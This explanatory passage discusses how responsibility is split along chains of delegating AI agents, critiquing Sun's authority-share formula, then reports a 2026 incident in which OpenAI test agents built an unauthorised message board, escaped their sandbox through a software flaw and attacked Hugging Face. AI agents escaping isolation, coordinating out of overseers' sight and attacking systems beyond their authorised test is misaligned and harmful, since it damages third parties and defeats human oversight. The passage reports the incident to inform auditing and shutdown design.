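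Sun also gives an upper limit on any single agent's share. For a chain of *k* agents, if *ᾱ* is the largest value of *α*, no share can exceed

1 − (1 − *ᾱ*)^*k*.

In the example, Sun's limit is 99.9%, although the largest actual share is 36%. One step in Sun's proof is wrong, but the limit still holds because no agent can keep more authority than it received. No share can therefore exceed *ᾱ*, which is 90% here. This simpler limit is never higher than Sun's, and it does not rise as the chain gets longer.

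The larger difficulty is that the formula divides responsibility by who had authority over the final decision, not by who made the mistake. Most coding subagents run commands without anyone reviewing them, so *α* is 1 at every handover. The formula then assigns all the responsibility to B and none to Maya, the main agent or A, even though A gave the faulty instruction. A company could also reduce its own share to zero by delegating everything, which would reward careless delegation.

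The formula also assumes that someone can quantify each transfer of authority, and it describes a single chain, not a tree in which several subagents contribute to one result. Sun's wider framework would lower *α* when the risk rises. Sun has planned experiments but not yet run them. In the medical one, a decision counts as unsafe if an agent has more than 70% of the authority over a severely ill patient. This requires experts to define in advance which decisions are safe.

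### Agents that organized without a parent

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents coordinated on a message board they had set up without permission. No parent agent had ordered them to attack.

OpenAI's technical report traces the events back to May, when agents in the company's test environment began using a shared software store to message each other. In early July, agents caused an outage of that store. Others later used a flaw in it to get out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face's systems.

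METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay for the assessment. They counted 1,206 agents on the board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 took part in the attack over six days. The investigators focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents or OpenAI's planned fixes.

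A delegation tree would record who started each of these agents and what task it received, but not the messages that led it to join the attack. Limits on depth and subagents would not have prevented the coordination, because no agent had to start another. There were 726,615 possible pairs among the 1,206 agents, and one message on a shared board could influence every agent that read it. To reconstruct the causes, an investigator would need to know which messages each agent read before it acted, as well as those it wrote.

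About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack. Some may have posted information that helped the attackers, so a list of only the attackers could leave out agents that contributed to it.

OpenAI had authorised the test but not the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. That decision did not approve the later attack, but it could matter in a dispute about liability. A useful record therefore includes alerts and the decisions people make about them.

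Stopping one agent and its descendants would also have done little in this case, because the board and the other agents that had read it would have remained. An owner who finds an unauthorised channel has to close it and stop every agent, on any branch, that could have used it.
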